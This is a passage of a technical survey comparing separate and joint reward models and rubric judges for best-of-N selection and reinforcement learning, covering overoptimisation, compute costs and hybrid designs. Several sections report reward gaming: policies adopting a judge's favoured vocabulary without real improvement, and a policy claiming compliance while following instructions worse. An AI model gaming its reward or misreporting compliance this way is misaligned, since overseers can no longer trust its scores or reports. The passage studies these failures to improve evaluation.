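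The judge also shows that the accuracy of individual verdicts can be a poor guide to how well a model selects runs. It answered "yes" for 94% of the runs, but only about 55% had passed, so at most about 61% of its verdicts can have been right. Yet the run it rated highest succeeded on 74 problems. Its probabilities ranked the runs usefully even when nearly all of them were on the "yes" side. Similarly, when FunDM used only 16 of Qwen's 36 layers, its overall ranking became less accurate, but it still solved at least 74 problems on average.

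Panchal also tested separate scorers on another set of coding problems, for which only stored vectors were available. Random choice would solve 28 of the 38 problems, and a perfect selector would solve 34. A version of CLM fine-tuned for this data solved 31, achieving half of the possible gain over random choice. But only 13 problems had both successful and failed runs, so one or two lucky choices could account for much of that gain.

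### What happens with more candidates

With pools of about eight runs, an occasional absurdly high score does limited damage. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger pools in document search. The researchers combined three search methods with four rerankers, which re-score the results of a first search. Two of the rerankers were open cross-encoders, and the other two were commercial products whose design the researchers couldn't confirm. The tests covered eight datasets, with up to 5,000 candidates per query, and measured how many of the right documents reached the top 10.

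The reranker improved on the first search at some pool size in 75 of the 87 combinations tested. But with the largest pool, 44 of those 75 did worse than the first search alone, and only 6 did best with it. Jacob and colleagues also found that the gap between the rerankers and a perfect reranker widened as the pool grew. When both kinds of model scored the whole collection, modern dual encoders often found more of the right documents than the rerankers.

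Some of the errors were bizarre. For a claim about lactate levels in Gabonese children with a rare syndrome, one reranker ranked a text about a dishwashing sink fourth. The dual encoder had ranked that text below 4,000 others and the right document sixth, but the reranker moved the right document down to 34th. Jacob and colleagues compare this with best-of-N, where each additional response is another chance for a bad one to score too high.

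They suspect that training is one cause. A dual encoder computes each vector only once, so it can compare every query in a training batch with every document. In one pair of models, the dual encoder was trained with 16,384 randomly chosen wrong documents per query and the cross-encoder with 4. A cross-encoder may therefore have been trained on few completely off-topic documents, and its scores for them can be erratic.

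Reward models could have the same problem, since separate encoding lets each criterion be trained on thousands of responses with little compute. But responses to one prompt usually share a topic, so a best-of-N scorer is rarely given an off-topic text like the one about dishwashing. Reinforcement learning is riskier in this respect, because the policy can drift towards unusual responses that score well.

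In later search experiments, giving a reranker more candidates sometimes made results worse. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small reranker did worse with 100 candidates than with 10, and worse than no reranking at all. In *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026), another cross-encoder did best with 50 candidates, and adding up to 300 brought in more noise than relevant documents. In *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026), a cross-encoder kept 21.84 percentage points more of the evidence needed for the answer when a simpler learned model removed weak candidates first. Using BM25 for this first step made the final result worse, so the first model has to be good enough not to discard the right documents.

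Other rerankers' scores changed little with more candidates. A small Qwen3 reranker in *RidgeRank* (2026) scored 60.8 with 5 candidates and 62.1 with 100, while the search engine alone scored 60.9. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) found no clear difference between 50 and 100 candidates for either the commercial decision model Jev or a scorer from OpenAI.

Capable language models can benefit from more candidates. In the original experiments by Jacob and colleagues, GPT-4o mini read and ranked 20 documents at a time, and its results improved steadily up to 1,000 candidates. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), a Gemini model that reasons before it answers improved ranking quality from 33 to 40 as the pool grew from 10 to 100. Both models read the query and the documents together, as the failing cross-encoders did, so joint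 reading can't explain why rerankers fail in large pools. The model's training and capability are more likely explanations.

### Overoptimisation of joint reward models

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments of every response would have been too expensive, so the researchers used one reward model as the standard for true quality. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the standard. The trained models' scores kept rising, while true quality, as measured by the standard, improved at first and then declined.

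They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the original policy. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/2b. The divergence grows slowly with N, since it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a bound of 1.8 for 16 responses and 4.5 for 256. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this bound to compare methods.

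The reward models in these experiments read the prompt and response together and had no written criteria, so overoptimisation can occur without any separation between response and criterion. It isn't inevitable, though. Wahi points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks responses perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. Depending on where the errors lie, quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

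The decline still occurs with recent reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each problem and kept the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, at the best number of answers per problem and at 512.

| Test | Best pool size | 512 answers | 512 answers, with penalty |
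|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

Independent noise would not produce these declines. Yu and colleagues attribute them to unusual answers, on which the reward model is unreliable. To correct for this, they train a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, and the penalty in the last column lowers its score accordingly. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical of 512 answers and ignoring the reward model worked best, with 22.1% correct.

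The penalty depends only on the prompt and the response, so a system with separate encoding could compute it once for each response, store it with its vector and apply it to every criterion. The penalty would catch responses that are strange regardless of the criterion, but would miss an ordinary letter with the wrong dose.

### Judges that read the rubric

Joint judges with written criteria can be overoptimised too. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubric rewards for medical and financial questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 mini read each response and decided which criteria it met. The researchers tracked true quality by having GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's responses with a stronger model's. With the initial rubrics, the trained model's win rate peaked early and then dropped quickly. Its scores on separate professional benchmarks also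 dropped.

The initial rubrics were least accurate on stronger responses, where accuracy matters most according to the theory. They agreed with GPT-4.1 about which response was better in 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as disagreements, and the rubrics often gave two good responses the same score, so the low figure doesn't mean that they scored the worse response higher.

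To fix this, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two very good responses at a time and had it turn the differences into new criteria. For one patient with serious symptoms, adding a criterion about urgent brain imaging separated two responses that had tied. After four rounds, agreement on strong responses reached 49.2%. Training with rubrics refined on a diverse set of responses raised the final win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical questions and from 37.2% to 49.6% on financial ones, and delayed the decline.

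Joint reading could not have fixed the initial rubrics, because they lacked the requirement that separated the two responses. A separate scorer using the same rubrics would have the same gap, in addition to whatever information its vectors lose. The experiment doesn't show how often the judge misread a criterion that was in the rubrics. GPT-4.1 supplied both the rubrics and the standard of quality, so human experts might have found other problems.

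Reading more material together can even introduce errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, scoring each answer against several criteria. A judge that can see the image may work out the right answer and give the response credit for it, even though the response never states it, so they hide the image from the judge. For criteria with a definite answer, a language model extracts the value from the response without being shown the correct one, and a program compares the two. In tests on failed responses, these measures reduced the number of criteria wrongly marked as met.

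For the letter to the patient, this method would extract "500 mg" and a program would compare it with 250 mg. The extractor still needs to read the response together with the description of what to look for, but the final check does not require joint reading.

Yu and colleagues explain that such precautions are worthwhile in training because any systematic mistake by the judge becomes an incentive for the policy, whereas mistakes in marking a fixed set of responses only add noise to the evaluation. They also set the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, so that less important criteria can't make up for essential ones. This addresses the problem with the counting scorer, provided the rubric lists "gives a dose" and "gives a phone number" as two essential criteria.

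A policy can also learn to use wording that a judge scores highly. Wahi reports that automatically revising a model's instructions raised a judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions adopted vocabulary that the judge favored, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. A dual encoder that responds strongly to shared words would be vulnerable to the same kind of exploitation.

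### Similarity to a reference text as a reward

Separate encoding also allows a simpler text reward that needs no written criteria. Someone writes a good reference answer, and the reward is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the response:

reward(r) = cos(f(r), f(reference))

In the simplified model by S and colleagues, a text's vector is the sum of the vectors of its parts. This model suggests what a policy would learn from this kind of scoring. Suppose the reference letter makes 20 statements, and the vectors of different statements are perpendicular and of length one. Suppose also that the statement with the wrong dose has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the correct statement, since the two differ in a single number.

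| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| The 20 statements, all correct | 1.000 |
| The 20 statements, with the wrong dose | 0.995 |
| 19 correct statements, with no dose | 0.975 |
| The 20 correct statements and 5 more useful ones | 0.894 |

Leaving out extra advice raises the policy's reward far more than correcting the dose does. A wrong dose also receives a higher reward than no dose, which is the opposite of what a doctor would want. GRPO, the training method that Zhang and colleagues used, compares the rewards for responses to the same prompt and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. If the responses in a group vary mainly in what they add or omit, and this deviation is 0.05, correcting the dose raises the reward by a tenth of the deviation. If the responses are identical except for the dose, dividing by the deviation magnifies the small difference in reward, and the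 policy can learn to correct the dose.

In this model, similarity is therefore most useful while responses differ in their main content, and least useful once the policy covers the right topics and has to get the details right. CLIP rewards for images fit this pattern, since they can help with missing objects but often fail when only the arrangement is wrong. But the perpendicular vectors are an idealisation, and a fine-tuned encoder could give numbers much more weight.

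CLM as released chose between coding runs by scoring each action's cosine similarity to the preceding text and averaging the scores over the run. The runs it chose solved 44 problems, fewer than the 54.9 expected from random choice. On these problems, fitting the context well was evidently not a sign of working code.

### How to detect an effect of separate encoding

The quality gap between the two designs should widen with N or with the number of training steps if separate encoding causes errors that optimisation exploits, but ordinary noise also widens it. With normally distributed quality and noise, the expected quality of the best of N responses is ρ · m, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality and m is again the expected highest of N draws. If ρ is 0.8 for a joint scorer and 0.7 for a separate one, the gap is 0.18 with 16 responses and 0.28 with 256, although neither scorer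 has a weakness that selection exploits.

The ratio of the two gains is more informative. In this example, the separate scorer achieves seven-eighths of the joint scorer's gain at every pool size. If that fraction shrinks as N grows, or if the quality of the separate scorer's choices falls while the joint scorer's keeps rising, the separate scorer's errors are concentrated among high-scoring responses. An experimenter could also weaken the joint scorer, for instance by training it on less data, until both designs rank the same share of random pairs correctly. Any difference at N = 256 then can't be due to average accuracy.

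For reinforcement learning, the comparison should use policies at the same KL divergence from the original policy, since one reward can move its policy away from the original faster than the other. Each scorer should also score the responses from the other's policy. If the joint scorer rejects many responses that the separate scorer rewarded highly, and people agree with the rejections, then encoding the texts together would have prevented those errors. If both scorers give high scores to the same bad responses, the cause is more likely to be the rubric or the training data.

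None of the following three studies measures how the gap between matched separate and joint reward models changes as optimisation pressure increases. Jacob and colleagues come closest. They used both designs on pools of up to 5,000 documents, and the joint models (cross-encoders) often fell behind the separate ones as the pool grew, but the models differed in training and the task was search. Panchal compared both designs on real outcomes, but with a pool fixed at about eight runs. Zhang and colleagues followed quality over many training steps, but only with joint judges.

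## Costs and designs between separate and joint reading

Separate encoding saves the most computation when the same vectors are reused in many comparisons. A search engine encodes a document once and compares it with every query that arrives. In reinforcement learning, each response is new, receives one verdict per criterion and is not used again. Only the criteria are reused, and they are usually much shorter than the responses. How much separate encoding saves in training therefore depends on how much work a joint judge has to repeat, and a joint judge can avoid most of that repetition.

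### A cost example in tokens

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses of 800 tokens each to one prompt, and the rubric has 10 criteria of 30 tokens each. A joint judge that starts over for every pair reads 830 tokens 160 times. A joint judge that saves its computation for each response reads that response once and then reads only the criteria.

| Method | Calculation | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
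| Joint, every pair from the start | 16 × 10 × (800 + 30) | 132,800 |
| Joint, reusing each response's computation | 16 × (800 + 10 × 30) | 17,600 |
| Separate | 16 × 800 + 10 × 30 | 13,100 |

Without reuse, joint reading processes ten times as many tokens as separate encoding. With reuse, it processes about a third more, so reuse removes 96% of the gap. The remaining gap of 4,500 tokens comes from reading the ten criteria again for each of the other 15 responses. The gap widens with longer criteria. If each criterion is 300 tokens long, joint reading with reuse processes 60,800 tokens and separate encoding processes 15,800.

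By the same calculation, joint reading in the earlier example of 1,000 responses and 20 criteria processes 16.6 million tokens if it reads each pair from the start, and 1.4 million with reuse. Separate encoding processes 0.8 million tokens, so reuse cuts the saving from separate encoding from twentyfold to less than twofold.

Search is different because the documents are already stored when a query arrives. For a new 30-token query and a million documents, a dual encoder processes the 30 tokens once, while a joint model would process them a million times, once per document, even if it had stored its computation for every document.

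### Reusing the computation for a response

The stored computation, called the KV cache, holds the numbers that later tokens need from each earlier token at each layer of a language model. *Fairway* (2026), a paper on scheduling such requests, explains that common serving software reuses the cache only for identical leading tokens and stops at the first block of text that differs. The response therefore has to come before the criterion in the judge's prompt for its computation to be reused. With the criterion first, the example would take 128,300 tokens, almost as many as with no reuse. *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses rubric rewards to train a model to do research, has a judge prompt in the order that allows reuse: question, response, criterion.

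For Qwen3-8B, the cache for an 800-token response takes up about 118 megabytes at the usual precision, compared with 8 kilobytes for a single vector of 4,096 numbers. Sixteen responses need 1.9 gigabytes, which a GPU can hold until the verdicts are computed. A million documents would need 118 terabytes, so the method suits training much better than search.

A causal language model can reuse its processing of a response across criteria if the response comes first, because each token's representation depends only on earlier text. As in separate encoding, the criterion therefore can't affect how the model processes the response. But the criterion's tokens can draw on every token of the prompt and the response at every layer, so the judge can still check the dose in the letter against the patient's note. Swapping the order of the response and the criterion would show whether the criterion's lack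 of influence on the response matters for accuracy. A bidirectional cross-encoder can't reuse its processing of the response, because a new criterion changes every token's representation.

Reusing a cache is riskier when a judge compares several responses in one prompt. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines judges whose cache combines pieces computed separately for each response, so each piece does not reflect the responses that come before it in the prompt. A judge that applies a rubric to one response at a time avoids this problem.

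Actual bills support the idea that separate requests cost less than their number suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language-model judges on 5,003 pairs, each with one text and one criterion. Judging one criterion per request cost about 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once for the OpenAI and Google models, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek's. Reuse is only part of the reason, because these judges also write out reasoning and an explanation, which the token example leaves out, and DeepSeek's requests went through a different mix of providers in the two runs.

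### All the criteria in one pass

A judge can also read the response once, then the whole rubric, and return a verdict for each criterion. This takes the same 17,600 tokens and needs no special software. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses such a judge to provide the reward in GRPO. The rubrics are written only once, so a stronger and more expensive model can write them, while a cheaper judge scores responses at every training step.

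The drawback is that one verdict can influence the next. Rao and Callison-Burch judge separately in their main setting to avoid such halo effects, which are well known from human raters. But their main conclusions held in both settings.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, tested a 4-billion-parameter judge that checks all criteria in one session. It can write and run short programs for requirements such as word limits, and did so in 59% of the training examples. It also worked well as a reward, both in best-of-N and in training. On average, policies trained with it beat those trained with 8-billion-parameter judges that compare two responses at a time. Training with the most accurate of those comparison judges led to a policy that produced responses claiming to comply with instructions, but it followed instructions less well than before training.

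### Several summaries of the response

Other designs start from separate encoding and make the comparison more capable. The poly-encoder of Humeau and colleagues keeps several vectors for the long text and one for the short text. Applied to a reward model, m learned codes each produce a different weighted average of the response's token vectors. Call these summaries u₁ to uₘ. The criterion's vector g(c) then determines how much each summary counts:

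wᵢ = exp(g(c) · uᵢ) / Σₖ exp(g(c) · uₖ)

s(r, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (g(c) · uᵢ)

One summary might hold the letter's medical details and another its tone, so a criterion about the dose would draw mainly on the first. If one summary matches the criterion much better than the others, the score is close to that best match, as in MaxSim with a single criterion vector. But the encoder still produces all the summaries without the criterion as input, so any detail missing from all of them is lost.

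Humeau and colleagues tested whether the design could pick the real next line of a conversation from 20 options. They also measured how long it took to pick a reply from 1,000 candidates on a GPU.

| Design | Correct choices | Time for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | 84.8% | 19 ms |
| Poly-encoder, 16 summaries | 86.3% | 18 ms |
| Poly-encoder, 360 summaries | 86.8% | 57 ms |
| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | 2,600 ms |

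The poly-encoder recovered between half and two-thirds of the cross-encoder's advantage over the dual encoder, and took very little extra time. Its gain over the dual encoder was smaller, at most 0.8 points, when the task was to find the Wikipedia article that a sentence came from. These experiments tested reply selection and search rather than rewards. The timings also favour models that store encodings, because the replies were available in advance and the cross-encoder processed the conversation again for each one.

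### A criterion that becomes a small network

*Hypencoder* (2025) changes the other side of the comparison. A large model reads the query and produces the weights of a small neural network, which then takes the document's single vector and returns a score. In a reward model, each criterion would become its own network:

s(r, c) = q_c(f(r))

This removes the restriction to one weighted sum. Take again the criterion "(A or B) and (C or D)" and a response vector with entries a, b, c and d, each 1 or 0. A network can compute

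(a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1) + (c + d) − max(0, c + d − 1)

The result is 2 if the letter meets both clauses and at most 1 otherwise. A dot product needed an extra entry for every pair of features to make this distinction. The gain is even larger for parity over 24 features, where a dot product needed at least 4,096 entries. A network can use the 24 original entries and about two dozen hidden units, because it only has to count the selected features and alternate between yes and no as the count rises. The network still can't recover a dose that the response vector doesn't contain.

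*Hypencoder Revisited* (Eichholtz, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original search experiments. On MS MARCO, the Hypencoder scored 0.387 and a similarly trained dual encoder scored 0.371 on the measure of how near the top the right passage appears. The Hypencoder also scored higher on four of the five other datasets in the original paper, but on only four of eight additional datasets.

The results on FollowIR, the test with changing instructions, are the most relevant to rubrics. After fine-tuning, the Hypencoder ranked documents better than the dual encoder on all three parts. But when the instructions changed, neither model's rankings shifted much in the right direction. On a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means no change, the Hypencoder scored between −3.5 and 0.3. A more flexible comparison evidently wasn't enough for it to apply new conditions.

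Eichholtz and colleagues also found the Hypencoder slower than ordinary vector search. The difference hardly matters for a reward model, because the Hypencoder scored all 8.8 million passages in about 0.8 seconds, while scoring 16 responses against ten criteria involves only 160 pairs. However, the evidence comes only from search.

### Training a dual encoder on a joint judge's scores

In distillation, a joint judge h scores a sample of pairs, and training the dual encoder reduces

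Σ (f(r) · g(c) − h(r, c))²

Eichholtz and colleagues describe distillation from cross-encoders as effective in search. After distillation, the system no longer needs the cross-encoder as a judge. Distillation can help with limits that come from learning, but it can't add dimensions to a vector that has too few.

Some search models learn only the difference between the judge's scores for two documents, which is enough to rank them. A rubric reward adds scores across criteria, so the dual encoder also has to match the scores themselves. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the judge scored for training. The system would then need new joint verdicts from time to time, which reduces the saving. These are reasons to test the distilled model while a policy is being optimised against it, and not only on a fixed set of responses.

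### A cheap score first

In best-of-N, a dual encoder could choose 16 of 256 responses, and a joint judge could then pick the best one, much as search engines re-rank their first results. With the same text lengths as before, this takes 222,700 tokens, compared with 281,600 if the joint judge reads all 256 and reuses its computation. This saves only 21% when both models are the same size, because the dual encoder still has to read every response. The method is useful mainly when the first model is much smaller. GRPO benefits less because it needs a score for every response, not just the best one.

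Another option is to send only the close calls to the expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two decision models as the first stage, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The first model's answer stood if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise a language-model judge decided. Both decision models are very cheap, even though they read the text and the criteria together. Jev judged all 5,003 pairs for about six cents.

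On most of the nine sets of test data, the two-stage system could match the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. But using Jev with the cheaper language-model judges raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. The judges made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong on criteria with several levels, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch compared verdicts with human labels and didn't train a policy.

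A dual encoder as the first stage might make different mistakes, which would leave more for the joint judge to correct. But its confidence could be misleading on the errors that matter here. If the vector doesn't record the dose, the letters with 250 mg and 500 mg get nearly the same score. That score may be far above the threshold, in which case the wrong letter never reaches the joint judge. It would be safer to have the joint judge score every criterion that names a fact or requires a comparison, not just the cases where the first score is close to the threshold.

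### Splitting compound criteria

Rewriting the rubric is the simplest change, and splitting compound criteria adds very few tokens to separate encoding. If 10 criteria of 30 tokens become 20 of 20 tokens, separate encoding processes 100 more tokens. Joint reading with reuse goes from 17,600 tokens to 19,200, and joint reading from the start nearly doubles, to 262,400.

Developers already write criteria this way for joint judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a template to prompt a language model for atomic criteria with little overlap, so that a judge can answer "yes", "part" or "no" to each one. *MetaRubric* (2026) turns the facts behind each criterion into multiple-choice questions. A reader model with 1.7 billion parameters answers them using only the response, and its answers add to the GRPO reward. For the letter, one question might be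 which of four doses it gives.

Both papers use split criteria or questions in rewards, but their models read the response and the question together. For separate encoding, the case for splitting depends on the proofs about thresholds. A relation such as "says which medicine to take in the morning" still has to stay within one criterion, as in the red car example.

### Small joint judges

Joint reading also takes less compute with a smaller model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model read the prompt, the response and one criterion. They obtained its verdict from a written answer, from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or from a probe, which is a linear classifier applied to the frozen model's internal state at the last token.

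The probe raised small models' scores substantially. On science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 with written answers, 0.449 with probabilities and 0.835 with the probe, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had processed the information needed for the verdict, but its written answers didn't reliably reflect it.

Xie and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy using different judges to provide the GRPO reward. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored the finished policies on the rubrics.

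| Judge used as the reward | Policy's rubric score | Total judging time |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 0.232 | – |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.643 | 2.3 hours |
| 8B, probe | 0.506 | – |
| 8B, written answers | 0.594 | 25.0 hours |

The small probe produced the best policy in about a tenth of the judging time. The comparison favours it in one respect, because the probes were trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and GPT-4o also did the final scoring. The judge with written answers had no such training. People preferred the policy trained with the probe to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, but Xie and colleagues don't report a similar comparison with the policy trained with written answers.

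The 8B probe agreed slightly better with GPT-4o on fixed responses, but it trained a worse policy than the 1.7B probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's scores clustered near the maximum, which left little difference between the scores of the responses GRPO compares. Separate scorers could have the same problem, and a test on fixed responses wouldn't reveal it.

The whole run took 8.9 hours with the small probe and 11.2 hours with the written answers, only 1.26 times as long. The difference is small because judging runs in parallel and the policy still has to write its responses and learn from them. Replacing the probe with a separate scorer that took no time could save at most the 2.3 hours of judging.

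A scorer can use even less compute if it doesn't read the response again. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trains a network with about 2 million parameters on the internal states that a language model produced while writing its answer. In best-of-8 selection on mathematics, this network matched or beat a text-reading scorer with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 settings. Its only criterion is the fixed requirement that the final answer be correct, and it takes no written criteria. The language model was also frozen, whereas reinforcement learning would change its internal states during training.

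### Judging fewer criteria

Many verdicts contribute nothing to training. Yazdani and colleagues found that all responses in a group received the same verdict on 52% to 81% of the criteria, depending on the data and the policy. In a weighted average, such a criterion changes every response's reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect GRPO's comparison of the responses.

Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the theory of school tests. It gives each response a quality z and each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. The probability of meeting the criterion is

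P = Φ(a · (z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's text. With φ as the normal density, the expected information from a verdict is

I = a² · φ(a · (z − b))² / (P · (1 − P))

For a = 1, the information is 0.64 when the response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion and 0.12 when it has a 98% chance. The system judges the responses in the group on the criterion with the most total information, updates its estimates of their quality, and chooses the next criterion. The estimated quality serves as the reward.

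Yazdani and colleagues tested this in GRPO with GPT-5.5 as a joint judge. A policy trained on half of the criteria met about as many criteria as one trained with ordinary GRPO on all of them, within 0.1 percentage points. Part of that result comes from the new reward itself. With all criteria, Rubric Response Theory scored 74.6% and ordinary GRPO scored 73.4%, so halving the criteria lost roughly the whole improvement. Ordinary GRPO scored 2.3 points lower when trained on a random half of the criteria. Each result comes from a single training run.

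The selection reduced judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by 24% to 29%. Judging was the longest part of each step, unlike in a system with a small local probe. Selection also saves less when combined with reuse. In the example with 10 criteria, judging only five halves the 132,800 tokens needed when every joint reading starts from the beginning. With reuse, it lowers the total from 17,600 to 15,200, or by 14%, because the judge still has to read every response once.
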